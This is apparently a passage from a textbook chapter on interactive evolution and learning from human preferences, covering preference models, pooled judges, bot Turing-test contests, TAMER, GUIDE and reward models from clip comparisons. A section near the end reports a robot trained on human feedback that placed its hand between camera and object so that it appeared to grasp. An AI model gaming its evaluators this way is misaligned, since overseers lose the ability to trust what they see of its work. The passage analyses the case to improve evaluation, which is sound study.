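| All questions first, then evolution | 0.716 | 0.986 |

Choosing clever questions made almost no difference. The most interesting result is the 0.716 in PotholeWorld, where evolving trees after asking all the questions was much worse than not evolving any. Milani and colleagues explain that few of the initial trees were good, so the program used all its questions to compare poor trees and learned a poor preference model. This resembles the example of the guard's head movements. The model was good enough to choose among the trees it had been fitted to, but evolution used it to judge trees that were quite different. The problem disappeared when the program kept asking the user about newly evolved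 trees.

However, the simulated users cared about exactly the four features in the model and never changed their minds. Someone who also cared about a fifth quality could not express that, no matter how many questions they answered. Milani and colleagues list the assumption of fixed, linear preferences as a limitation.

### Evolving the preference model itself

In the systems described so far, evolution produces the behaviour and another method fits the preference model. *RankNEAT* (Pinitas, Makantasis and colleagues, 2022) used NEAT to evolve the preference model itself and did not evolve any agents. The model had to predict which of two moments in a game a player had found more exciting.

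The data came from 262 two-minute videos of three platform games. Players had watched recordings of their own games and marked how their excitement rose and fell. The researchers cut the videos into three-second pieces and paired pieces from the same video. An existing image-recognition network turned each piece into 768 numbers, and the model gave each number a weight. NEAT changed these weights and added or removed connections, using the negative average loss as fitness. The researchers did not let NEAT add hidden nodes, because in early tests the larger models quickly fitted the quirks of the training data and did poorly on new data.

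They compared evolution with gradient training of the same model, using three games and three thresholds for how different two moments had to be. After 1,500 steps, the evolved models were significantly more accurate in five of the nine tests. Much of this lead arose because the gradient-trained models got worse as training went on. Pinitas and colleagues acknowledge that stopping the training earlier would probably have prevented the decline. The best models from each method were within one percentage point of each other in two games, and evolution led by 2.0 to 2.6 points in the third.

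One gradient step used ten pairs, while each trial of an evolved model used every pair in the training data, so the steps were not equivalent either. Evolution still finished sooner because the computer could test many models at once. The study shows that evolution can fit a preference model about as well as gradient training, with some sign of an advantage on the hardest game.

The best models correctly predicted the player's preference for about 61% to 77% of pairs from players who were not in the training data, compared with 50% for guessing. They were most accurate when the player had marked a large difference between the two moments. Such a model would therefore be least reliable late in evolution, when the agents have become alike.

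### Combining several judges

A preference model for one person depends on how many questions that person will answer. Several people can provide more answers, but combining them removes only some kinds of error. Suppose each judge's score is the agent's true quality, plus a bias b that all the judges share, plus an independent error with standard deviation s. The typical error in the average of k judges is then

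√(b² + s²/k)

If the judges' shared bias is 5 points and their independent error is 10, one judge is typically wrong by 11.2 points, the average of five judges by 6.7, and the average of a hundred by 5.1. Adding more judges will not bring the error below 5. If the judges all tend to overrate fast-moving agents, a model fitted to their pooled answers will learn to overrate them too, and evolution will produce faster and faster agents.

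Averages also work badly when people have different tastes. Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to guide the evolution of images. Each person rated the nine images in a generation from 1 to 5 for five cents. Five people rated each generation and a run lasted ten generations, so a run cost $2.50. Altogether, 726 people completed 2,300 of these tasks, or about three each. Few can have become very tired, but a program could not have learned much about any one person's taste.

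In early tests, selecting images by their average rating worked poorly. The interesting images divided people, so averaging favoured images that most people found mediocre. For example, an image rated 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1 averages 2.6 and loses to one that everybody rates 3. Lehman and Miikkulainen instead gave each image offspring in proportion to how many people rated it highest. The divisive image might get two of the five votes, and therefore 40% of the offspring, while the image with all 3s might get none.

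A pooled preference model can hide the same kind of division. If 60 out of 100 people prefer guard A to guard B, the model learns that A is slightly better. This could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent and each person would choose A 60% of the time, or that 60 people strongly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B. Choosing A does little harm in the first case but disappoints 40 people in the second. Asking everyone again would distinguish the two cases, because people who are nearly indifferent would repeat their answer only 52% of the time, while people with strong preferences would nearly always repeat it.

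Hornby and Bongard describe a 2014 experiment in which the program had to detect such a division by itself. Two simulated judges guided the four-legged robot past the wall, each answering one question a minute for 30 minutes. The program fitted a model to each judge and a joint model to both. If the joint model could reproduce every answer, the program treated the judges as agreeing and used the joint model. Otherwise, it gave each robot the higher of its scores from the two separate models.

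| Judges | Successful runs out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One, who preferred the right | 53 (17.7%) |
| Two, who both preferred the right | 86 (28.7%) |
| Two, one who preferred the right and one the left | 25 (8.3%) |

The project report's figures do not support its conclusion that two users do better working together than separately. If each worked separately with a 17.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.823² = 32%, slightly more than the 28.7% they achieved together. Working separately would need a second computer, so pooling may still be worthwhile when computing time is scarce.

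The judges who disagreed about the route had the same goal, since both ways round the wall lead to the target, but they still did worse than one judge alone. Hornby and Bongard suggest three reasons. Fitting three models left less time for evolution. Using the higher of two scores split a population of only 30 robots between two routes. The program also often failed to detect the disagreement, and used the joint model in 53% of generations, compared with 69% when the judges agreed.

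The program failed to detect the judges' disagreement because the two judges never saw the same robots. One judge might praise a robot for going right while the other rejected a very similar robot, and the joint model could fit both answers by memorising the small differences between the robots. The researchers had kept the robots separate partly to give the joint model more varied examples. If the judges had given opposite answers about even one shared pair of robots, no model could have reproduced both answers, and the program would have detected the disagreement.

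## Testing whether the evolved agents are good

A player who has spent an hour breeding guards, always keeping the ones that looked most alert, will probably say the final guard looks alert. This is weak evidence that the guard is good, because the player would have discarded it otherwise. Their approval mainly confirms that the selection worked.

Luck can also make an evolved agent look better than it is. *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) proposes evolving computer-controlled players, or bots, whose fitness is how often the people they fight mistake them for humans. Five bots join a shooting game, and after about five judgements each one mutates and crosses with the most successful. Suppose people mistake every bot for a human half the time. A given bot then has a 6 in 32 chance of getting at least four "human" verdicts out of five, so there is a 65% chance that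 at least one of the five bots seems to fool people at least 80% of the time.

Having the same people judge the agents again would correct for luck, but a player who overrates fast head turns would still always approve of the guard that evolved from their feedback.

### Four claims that need different tests

"The guard is good" can mean at least four things:

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| It pleases its trainer | The trainer compares it with other agents without knowing which is which |
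| It pleases other people | People who took no part in the training judge it |
| It performs the task | The program measures a result, such as intruders caught |
| It behaves well in new situations | It plays on levels and against opponents that nobody used in training |

A guard can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. For example, a guard that stands in the only doorway might catch every intruder on the training map, but bore viewers and be useless on a map with two doors. The Super Mario breeding study measured how far the controllers travelled, which is evidence for the third claim but not the second.

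### A tournament of 156 teams

NERO battles test the last two claims together, because a team has to fight opponents that its trainer has never seen. In 2011, students on an online AI course taught by Peter Norvig and Sebastian Thrun could submit a team as an optional assignment. The 156 teams played a round robin, in which every team meets every other. *Evaluating team behaviors constructed with human-guided machine learning* (Karpov, Johnson and Miikkulainen, 2015) analyses the tournament, and *Interactive Neuroevolution* summarises the results. The top seven teams won 137, 130, 126, 126, 125, 124 and 123 times. If each pair met once, the winner beat 88% of its 155 opponents.

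The trainers' opinions had no effect on these scores, so a high place is much better evidence that a team is good than its player's satisfaction. However, it isn't necessarily evidence about evolution, because other learning methods may have produced some of the teams. Karpov, who led the development of the OpenNERO software used in the tournament, writes that students could "evolve and/or train" their teams.

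The researchers classified the teams by what their robots did in various situations and found ten main strategies. None was clearly more successful than the others, and how well a team carried out its strategy mattered most. This makes teams hard to judge by eye, because the easiest thing to see is the strategy, such as whether a team charges or hangs back, and that is a poor guide to whether it will win. A future tournament could measure how well trainers judge their teams despite this by asking them to predict their team's place beforehand.

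### Why a cycle defeats a single score

The textbook also reports that the best teams formed a cycle:

| Team | Against A | Against B | Against C | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Win | Loss | 1 |
| B | Loss | – | Win | 1 |
| C | Win | Loss | – | 1 |

A score that predicted all three matches would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A. The first two conditions put A above C, which contradicts the third. Any ranking of these teams therefore gets at least one match wrong.

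Predicting probabilities instead of winners does not help. The choice model from earlier sections bases each prediction on the difference between two scores, and the three differences always cancel out:

(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. The model cannot score every team above the one it usually beats, so the best it can do is give all three the same score and predict 50% for every match.

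A team's number of wins also depends on which other teams enter. Suppose ten more teams join that play exactly like C. B beats all of them and A loses to all of them, so B now has 11 wins and A still has 1, even though neither team has changed and A still beats B.

Some cycles occur by chance. If three teams are evenly matched, a single round of battles between them produces a cycle one time in four. The seven best teams in the tournament form 35 groups of three, so if they were all evenly matched, about nine groups would produce cycles by chance. Repeating the battles can distinguish these from real cycles. The textbook concludes that NERO probably has no single best strategy, and the similar success of the ten strategies supports this even without the cycle.

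A designer should report results against several kinds of opponent as well as the total, because a player who practises only against B would think that team A was excellent.

New maps and tasks matter as much as new opponents. In the 2023 Neural MMO competition, participants trained agents for a game world with 128 players, and the organisers tested them on tasks, maps and opponents that the agents had never met. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the top entry scored four times as high as the organisers' baseline after at most eight hours of training on one graphics card. These agents learned by reinforcement learning, but the same test would work for evolved controllers. Comparing entries with a baseline shows which one coped best with new situations, but the designer also has to test an agent on its training maps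 to measure how much its performance drops on new ones.

### Judging Mario from recordings

Researchers have tested whether agents convince other people by running contests based on the Turing test, in which judges try to tell machines from humans. Shaker, Togelius and colleagues, in *The Turing Test Track of the 2012 Mario AI Championship*, describe one with 73 judges, whom the organisers recruited at a conference and through social networks. The videos showed three bots and two human players, one expert and one novice, playing three short levels. Each judge watched two pairs of videos, each about a minute long, and said which player in each pair seemed more human-like. Judges could also answer "both equally" or "none of them".

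The organisers scored each player like this:

score = (times chosen / times shown) / sum of the same ratio for all five players

The table gives their results, with one extra column that leaves out undecided judges.

| Player | Times shown | Times chosen | Chosen when shown | Official score | Chosen when the judge had a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice human | 45 | 27 | 60% | 31.0% | 75% |
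| VLS (bot) | 68 | 34 | 50% | 25.8% | 61% |
| Expert human | 60 | 27 | 45% | 23.2% | 64% |
| TomAgent (bot) | 54 | 16 | 30% | 15.3% | 43% |
| WSU-Mario-CAT (bot) | 65 | 6 | 9% | 4.8% | 13% |

Judges chose VLS in half the pairs in which they saw it, so its official score of 25.8% is not the rate at which it passed for human. The five scores have to add up to 100%, so a sixth player would have lowered the average even if the judges had thought no worse of the other five.

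In about a quarter of the comparisons, the judge chose neither video, and the formula counts this against both players. By that formula, VLS seemed more human than the expert. If the undecided comparisons are left out, the expert scores slightly higher. Shaker and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, so the contest does not show that the bot was more convincing than the human.

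The judges were often wrong about the humans. When they had a preference, they chose the other player over the expert in 15 of 42 cases and over the novice in 9 of 36. Some of these comparisons may have been between the two humans, where one had to lose, so the number of real mistakes could be lower. Shaker and colleagues conclude that experts are more easily mistaken for bots than beginners are, but there was only one player of each kind, so the difference may have come from those two individuals.

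Before the contest, the designers of VLS and TomAgent had used other viewers' opinions to make their bots more human-like. For VLS, 30 people each compared a game played by the bot with one played by a human and answered questions such as which player was better at crossing gaps. The designers then adjusted the corresponding settings, nearly doubling the distance the bot keeps from a gap. The contest therefore tested whether one group's approval carries over to another, and for VLS it apparently did. The earlier version of VLS did not compete, so the results do not show how much the adjustments helped.

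### Judging an opponent during a fight

In the BotPrize contests, the judges played against the bots. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) describes the first contest, held in 2008 with the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. In each ten-minute round, a judge fought one human and one bot, then rated both on a five-level scale from "not very humanlike bot" to "human". The organisers gave every character the same appearance and a random name, turned off chat and chose a map that the programmers were unlikely to know. To pass, a bot had to convince four of the five judges that it was human.

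No bot passed, and only three of the five humans did. The judges failed to recognise a human in 8 of 25 ratings and mistook a bot for a human in 5 of 25. The averages were more reliable than the individual verdicts, because every human had a higher mean rating than every bot. Hingston describes an earlier study with the opposite pattern of mistakes. Its judges watched recordings of the game Quake and recognised 16 of 18 humans but only 27 of 48 bots, so a designer cannot assume that judges will make the same kinds of mistakes in a different test.

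The test itself caused one of the mistakes. A judge made himself invisible, noticed that a human opponent could still follow him and wrongly concluded that the opponent was a bot. The organisers' changes to the game had probably left the judge's name floating above his invisible body.

For 2010, Hingston made judging part of the game. Each player carries a gun with one setting for bots and another for humans. The right setting kills the opponent and earns ten points, while the wrong one kills the shooter and costs ten. It works only once on each opponent, so players cannot test their guesses. Someone who is right with probability p gains, on average,

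10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points

At p = 0.6 this is 2 points, compared with 1 for an ordinary kill. Players therefore have a reason to look carefully, but also to use another weapon when unsure, so the results may leave out the most doubtful cases.

Two bots won the BotPrize grand prize in 2012 because players judged them human more than half the time. In *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen report 52.2% for MirrorBot from 23 judgements and 51.9% for their own bot, UT^2, from 27. That is 12 and 14 "human" verdicts, so changing one verdict would have put either bot below 50%. The next best bot scored 36.0%, so it is fairly likely that the winners were more convincing than most of their rivals, but the evidence that their true rates were above 50% is very weak.

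The human players scored lower than both winners. According to UT News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012), they averaged 40%, so the judges identified humans less accurately than they would have by guessing at random. When a bot scores higher than people on such a test, it has matched the judges' idea of a human player, which may be quite different from how people play.

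### Looking human and playing well

In the 2008 BotPrize, the bot that killed the most opponents, more than any human did, came eighth out of ten for humanness. The gap between skill and humanness was larger in Mario. The winner of a 2009 contest for playing well used a pathfinding algorithm and cleared every level. A video of it drew a million views, which Shaker and colleagues attribute to how unlike a human it played. WSU-Mario-CAT, whose designers had trained its neural network mainly to finish levels, came last with the judges in the 2012 contest. It spent much of its time running right and often ducked for no reason, whereas the humans sometimes stood still.

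Fast reactions and perfect aim win games, so a fitness function for winning rewards them, but judges treat them as signs of a machine. Schrum and colleagues faced this conflict in UT^2. They evolved its combat network with a method based partly on NEAT, rewarding it for causing damage, avoiding damage and not running into walls. All three are part of playing well, so the team added limits to make the bot look human, such as making it shoot less accurately when it moved fast or its target was far away. The bot also followed recorded human paths when it explored or got stuck. The other winner's programmer argues in *MirrorBot* that it seemed human because it mirrored other players' behaviour, which is different from playing well.

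Deliberate mistakes also fooled some judges in 2008, so a designer who selects only for looking human may breed clumsy agents. Clumsiness might be welcome in an opponent that players are supposed to enjoy fighting, but not in a teammate they rely on.

### A hand that seemed to grasp

People who rate an agent's human-likeness are judging its appearance, but appearance can mislead them about whether the agent has completed a task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was trained with human feedback to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains that the person saw the scene from only one angle and could not tell this from a real grasp.

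The illusion works because a picture does not record distance. In a simple camera's picture, a point x units to the side and z units away appears at position x/z. A fingertip with x = 1 and z = 2 appears at 0.5, and so does the middle of a ball with x = 2 and z = 4, although the ball is twice as far away. The hand covers the ball and seems to hold it. A second camera at the side would show the gap.

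The robot did not need any intention to deceive. Moving a hand into the line of sight is probably easier to learn than closing it around an object, and if both get the same approval, training does not push the robot to learn a real grasp. Interactive evolution can go wrong in the same way. A guard that turns its head may look watchful from above even if a wall blocks its view.

A simple measurement, such as whether the ball rises when the hand does, would reveal this mistake, but adding more judges would not if they all watched the same video.

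### A sounder test

A designer who wants to know whether a player has bred alert guards should first stop all training, so that nobody can adjust the guards after seeing the test. The test also needs a comparison, such as guards from an equally long run in which a program chose the parents at random. If judges like those guards just as much, the player's choices contributed little.

All the guards then play the training levels and several new ones that someone other than the trainer has chosen. If the player's guards catch 80% of intruders on the training levels and 50% on the new ones, they have learned habits that suit the training levels. The randomly bred guards play the same levels to show whether the new ones are harder.

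New judges watch recordings from both sets of levels without knowing how the guards were trained or which guards belong to which group. The program randomises the order, shows each scene from two angles, and removes names and anything else that might give the groups away. It helps to ask a few judges afterwards what they based their answers on, because a test can easily create a false clue, as happened with the invisible player in the BotPrize.

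The designer also records objective data, such as intruders caught, time taken to react and collisions with walls. These don't measure alertness directly, but they help the designer interpret the ratings. If judges give high ratings to a guard that catches nobody, the designer should look for an illusion like the robot hand. A guard that catches everyone but gets poor ratings may be effective without looking alert, and the designer has to decide which matters more.

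Some pairs should appear twice, with the two guards in swapped positions, because the judges' consistency affects what the overall result means. Suppose the repeats suggest that judges choose the group they really prefer 80% of the time, and that 60% of all choices go to the player's guards. If x is the share of judges who really prefer those guards, then

0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.6

so x is two-thirds. Without the repeats, the designer would have underestimated how many people preferred the player's guards. The calculation assumes that the judges' slips are random and equally common in everyone.

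The designer should also report each judge's results separately. Suppose ten judges make 20 comparisons each, and 120 of the 200 choices favour the player's guards. If all 200 choices were independent coin tosses, a result at least this good would happen only about 3 times in 1,000. But the total would also be 120 if six judges always chose the player's guards and the other four never did. The test would then have collected only ten independent opinions, and if each judge were equally likely to favour either group, at least six would favour the player's guards 38% of the time. The designer needs the separate results to distinguish these cases. If judges differ this much, the designer would learn far more by asking 40 people to make five comparisons each than by asking ten people to make 20.

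## What interactive evolution implies for learning from human preferences

A designer who has collected people's judgements of guards can use them to improve a single controller, called the policy, through reinforcement learning instead of breeding new guards. The policy receives a reward after each step, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. The reward usually comes from the game, but it can come from people's reactions when no formula captures what the designer wants. Developers train chatbots on human preferences in much the same way.

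### TAMER and live feedback

In *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone had people train an agent to play Tetris by rewarding or punishing its actions. By its third game, the agent was clearing more than 50 lines on average. It learned about ten times faster than the best agents that had no human help, although this doesn't show which kind of agent would eventually play better. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), trainers practised for about ten minutes and then trained the agent for about 15.

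Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) divide the method into three parts. The program first determines which recent actions a piece of feedback refers to. It then fits a model that predicts the person's feedback for any action in any situation. Finally, the agent picks the action with the highest prediction. If the model predicts −0.6 for turning left at a wall and 0.4 for turning right, the agent turns right.

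Deep TAMER, a 2018 version of TAMER that uses deep neural networks, accounts for reaction delay by spreading each piece of feedback over a stretch of the recent past. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports that this stretch runs from 4 seconds to 0.2 seconds before the feedback. If the credit is spread evenly, an action that lasted one second within that stretch gets 1/3.8 of it, or 26%. The rest goes to whatever else the agent was doing, so the model needs many examples to learn which action earned the praise.

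A TAMER agent does not add up future rewards. It relies on the person to think ahead, for example by punishing a Tetris move that leaves a gap, even though the gap causes trouble only later. Not adding up rewards also helps when the person is too generous. If someone rates everything 0.3 too high, the two predictions at the wall become −0.3 and 0.7, and the agent still turns right. Agents that add up their feedback may go round in circles to collect the extra praise, but a TAMER agent gains nothing by doing so.

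### Pairs of clips

TAMER needs a person to watch the agent while it learns. That is impossible when learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of play, as it did for the deep reinforcement learning of the 2010s. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore had people judge less than 1% of what the agent did. Three processes ran at the same time:

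1. The policy played, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program took pairs of clips from this play, each one or two seconds long, and a person said which was better, that they were equal or that they could not be compared.
3. The program fitted a reward model, a neural network that gives every moment a reward, to all the answers so far.

The reward model is a preference model that scores moments instead of whole controllers. A clip's score is the sum of its moments' rewards, and the usual choice model turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that the person prefers one over the other. The person never says which moment mattered, so each answer raises the predicted rewards throughout the preferred clip and lowers them throughout the other. The model needs many comparisons to learn which moments the preferred clips have in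 common.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If one clip scores 5 more than the other, the choice model alone gives it a 99.3% chance of being preferred. Allowing for random answers lowers this to 0.9 × 99.3 + 5 = 94.4%. If the person misclicks, the loss is 2.9 instead of 5.0, so one mistake on an obvious pair does less damage to the model.

With 700 human comparisons per task, which take 35 to 58 minutes at three to five seconds each, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, the results were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of learner trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress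 towards passing another car and the score rises only when the agent passes one.

The evidence from real people is more limited than these totals suggest, because each task had only one run with human feedback, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks. The researchers also made all 900 comparisons used to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, which took less than an hour. Nobody had written a fitness function for a backflip, so this demonstrates the method's purpose well, but it is weak evidence about what ordinary users could teach.

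### How preference training is done now

According to *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026), developers of large generative models typically collect preferences in fixed batches, fit a reward model to them and then train against that model. In the 2017 system, by contrast, people kept judging new clips as the policy changed.

Other methods skip the reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization, and Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use a close relative. Suppose a person prefers one action to another in the same situation, and the policy currently chooses them with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The predicted chance of that preference is

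P = p₁^β / (p₁^β + p₂^β)

where β sets how strongly the difference counts. With β at 1 and probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, P is 0.33. Training changes the policy to raise P, and once the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05, P is 0.9. The policy therefore serves as its own preference model.

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same formula to whole runs by multiplying the probabilities of all the actions in each run, so small differences compound quickly. If every action in one run is 10% more likely than its counterpart in the other, the ratio after 100 steps is about 13,800 to 1, so the exponent has to be small. *SP3O* (2026) also works without a reward model, but it compares short segments and uses the preferences to estimate how much better one segment is than the other.

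Cai and colleagues collect human preferences live. The program shows a person where a simulated car is about to go, and the person takes over if the path looks dangerous. The program then records that the person's action was better than the agent's, both at that moment and at the next few predicted positions. This method therefore applies a judgement to future moments, whereas TAMER applies it to past ones. The correction may not suit those future positions. For example, steering left may avoid a parked car now but hit a wall if repeated two seconds later.

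### How the routes differ

| | Interactive evolution | TAMER | Reward model (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | Usually a controller's whole trial | What a live agent has just done | Two clips of one or two seconds |
| What changes | Which controllers breed | A model of the person's feedback, which also chooses the actions | A reward model, and one policy trained on it |
| Judgements | 10 to 20 picks in a typical session; about 32 operations in the hard maze | About 15 minutes of feedback in Tetris | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game |
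| Trials | 90 to 180 for Super Mario; 7,481 for the hard maze | Three games to clear over 50 lines | Up to thousands of hours of play |
| What is left when the person leaves | The controllers, but no record of the person's taste | The model, which can go on playing | The policy, and a reward model that can train others |
| How diversity is kept | Species, novelty search, different users | One agent, so nothing keeps alternatives | Random variation in one policy's actions |

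None of the studies in the table gave evolution and reinforcement learning the same task and the same number of human judgements, so the figures do not show which method uses those judgements more efficiently. Much of the difference between the figures comes from what people judged. Watching nine ten-second animations and picking one, in each of 20 generations, takes 30 minutes and yields at most 63 bits of information. A person who compares a pair of clips every four seconds can make 450 comparisons in the same time, yielding up to 450 bits.

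Evolution could use those comparisons too, because a reward model fitted to clips can score a controller's whole trial and so serve as the fitness function. A fair test would give each method 700 comparisons and the same amount of play, then have strangers judge the final agents. Short clips would not help either method much with qualities that take longer to see, such as whether a guard patrols its whole area.

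The last row of the table matters when people's preferences change. A NERO team quickly learned to avoid an enemy because a few of its robots still ran away. A single policy has no such alternatives to draw on, so it must find the new behaviour through random variation in its actions.

### GUIDE: ten minutes with 50 trainers

Zhang and colleagues tested live feedback with 50 adults who had no knowledge of the method or the games. Most earlier studies had fewer than ten participants. The agents learned to bowl, to find treasure in a partly visible maze, and to catch a fleeing opponent in a similar maze. *CREW* (2024), which describes the software platform, includes instructions for the same three games. In the maze games, the trainer's task is to get the agent to the treasure or the opponent as quickly as possible, so people were helping with a goal that the game could already measure.

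People moved the mouse up and down a scale while they watched, instead of clicking "good" or "bad". The program shifted their feedback back in time, by two seconds for bowling and one second for the other games, and added it to the game's own reward. It also trained a second network to imitate each person's feedback. After ten minutes the person left, and the second network provided the feedback for another ten.

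In bowling, every method did about equally well. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning algorithm without human feedback, and it reached that algorithm's level in half the time. Zhang and colleagues give the 30% figure while discussing the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, but the average over all 50 participants was also well above the algorithm without feedback. GUIDE also beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

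The comparison with Deep TAMER does not show that a sliding scale is better than buttons. GUIDE also received the game's reward and planned ahead, whereas Deep TAMER learned only from the person and considered only the next judgement. Any of the three differences could explain the gap.

GUIDE adds up feedback over time, so in a game without a penalty for each step, a trainer who gives positive feedback on average would reward the agent for taking longer. The maze games happen to prevent this because they subtract 1 point for every step and the feedback lies between −1 and 1. If a trainer gives 0.3 on average, the agent still loses 0.7 points per step.

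### From live scores to comparisons

GUIDE's imitation network learns a single score for each behaviour, but trainers may score the same behaviour differently as the agent improves. Ji and Chen's Pref-GUIDE relies entirely on the feedback recorded from GUIDE's 50 trainers and changes only what happens after a trainer leaves.

The program takes ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and compares every pair, which gives 45 comparisons. It counts two scores as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale, which is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, scores of 0.30, 0.36 and −0.20 give a tie between the first two and a win for each of them over the third. The program then fits a reward model to each trainer's comparisons.

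The 45 comparisons contain no more information than the ten scores they come from, whose order carries at most 21.8 bits. They help because the program discards unwanted variation in the scores. If a trainer becomes stricter over ten minutes, their standard will hardly change within five seconds, so the comparisons are almost free of that drift. The margin for ties removes the effect of small, unintended hand movements.

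In a second version, all 50 reward models vote on each pair of behaviours. If 35 prefer the first and 15 the second, the label might be 0.7, which records the disagreement. A new reward model learns from these labels. Voting reduces the effect of one person's mistakes and habits, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of the trainers share.

Ji and Chen then let the agents train for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. They present the results as learning curves:

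| Method | With the 15 best-scoring trainers | With all 50 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one trainer | Better than GUIDE in all three games | Slightly worse than GUIDE at finding treasure |
| Votes from all the trainers' models | Best of the methods based on feedback | Best of the methods based on feedback |

With voting, the agents in both maze games even did better than agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts. Removing either the five-second limit or the margin for ties made the results worse. This supports the idea that standards drift, and is better evidence for it than the plots of inconsistent scores that first suggested it.

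The comparison with GUIDE does not remove voting's advantage in the amount of feedback. An agent trained on one person's comparisons gets ten minutes of feedback, while one trained on the vote gets feedback from 50 people, or more than eight hours in the maze games. Ji and Chen partly address this by fitting one model to everyone's feedback at once. This did better than voting in bowling but worse in the maze games, so how the feedback is combined seems to matter as well as how much there is.

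The method leaves some errors uncorrected. It applies the same delay correction to every trainer in a given game. Scores are half a second apart, so if a trainer reacts a second later than assumed, the program matches each score to behaviour two scoring intervals after the behaviour being judged. An agent also rarely does anything very different within five seconds, so the model must learn from many small comparisons that finding the treasure is much better than spinning near the start.

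### Comparing groups of behaviours

Choosing from a panel, as in Biomorphs or the Super Mario study, lets people see the alternatives together. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) bring something similar to reinforcement learning in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their program sorts an agent's recent behaviours into a tree of similar groups and draws it as a wheel. The person picks two groups, watches the clips and says which group is better. They can also move a clip from one group to the other.

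If the groups contain five and eight clips, there are 40 possible pairs between them. The program uses only eight, enough for every clip to appear at least once. When the researchers used all the pairs, policies often got stuck on poor solutions.

Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning each taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right, spending 21 minutes with this program and 21 minutes comparing single pairs. With groups, they produced 86.7% more preferences on average, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% for single pairs. The robots' average reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a summary from FCAI, the Finnish research centre involved, leads with a 60% improvement, which matches this uncertain difference in reward, though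 it mentions the small number of participants.

The program derives each preference, which is a pair, from a person's decision about groups, so 86.7% more preferences does not mean 86.7% more decisions. People also found the new program harder to use. The person who got the best result training the robot said that choosing between two clips took less mental effort.

The paper's larger claim, a 69.34% improvement, comes from simulated judges on six tasks. When every method was limited to the same number of preferences, the average results, on a scale adjusted to make the tasks comparable, were:

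| How the simulated judge chose what to compare | Average result |
|---|---|
| Groups that the judge found by exploring | 0.920 |
| Single pairs that the program suggested | 0.582 |
| Groups that the program suggested | −0.003 |

Judging groups therefore did not help in itself once the extra preferences were removed. Choosing what to compare may have helped, although the lead over single pairs was not significant (p = 0.078). The simulated explorer also had an unfair advantage because it used the true rewards to pick groups ranging from poor to excellent, while a real person has to find those groups by watching clips.

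### Are comparisons steadier than scores?

Two reasons so far to prefer comparisons over scores are that a generous mood changes scores but not their order, and that people scored the virtual dog's detour according to what the dog had done before.

Christiano and colleagues say they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but their published experiment did not test this. It used a program that supplied either perfect comparisons or perfect scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards there vary so much in size, and neither was consistently better in the Atari games. Such an experiment can show which kind of answer is easier to learn from, but not which kind people give more reliably.

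Pref-GUIDE is a closer test because both methods used the same people's feedback, and learning from comparisons usually worked better than learning from scores. However, people gave only scores, which were then converted into comparisons. The result supports treating scores as relative over short periods, which a designer can do without asking people for anything different.

Comparisons also lose information about how much better one clip is than another. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recovers some of this information by letting people rate the difference on a scale from 0 to 1, but this brings back the problem that people use scales differently.

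People are often inconsistent even when comparing chatbot answers. In the study described earlier, people who compared the same pairs of answers again three days later repeated their choice only 68% of the time. Two long answers about tax law are harder to keep in mind than two short clips of a hopping robot. Consistent judgments can also be wrong, as when someone always picks the more confident answer.

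### How much depends on what people are shown?

In interactive evolution, people can breed only from controllers that they see or that the computer keeps. In the maze task, users needed far fewer trials when they could ask for new kinds of behaviour.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. Early on it mostly falls, and if the only comparisons rank standing above lying down, it learns to stand still. It also needs comparisons that rank crawling forward above lying still. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the ball in play almost forever.

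In the decision-tree experiments with PASTEL, too, asking every question before evolution began ruined the result in one of the two games. Choosing questions cleverly mattered much less in both traditions. PASTEL did about as well with random questions, and Christiano and colleagues found that picking clips on which their models disagreed worsened performance on some tasks. It seems more important to keep asking as the agent changes than to find the ideal question.

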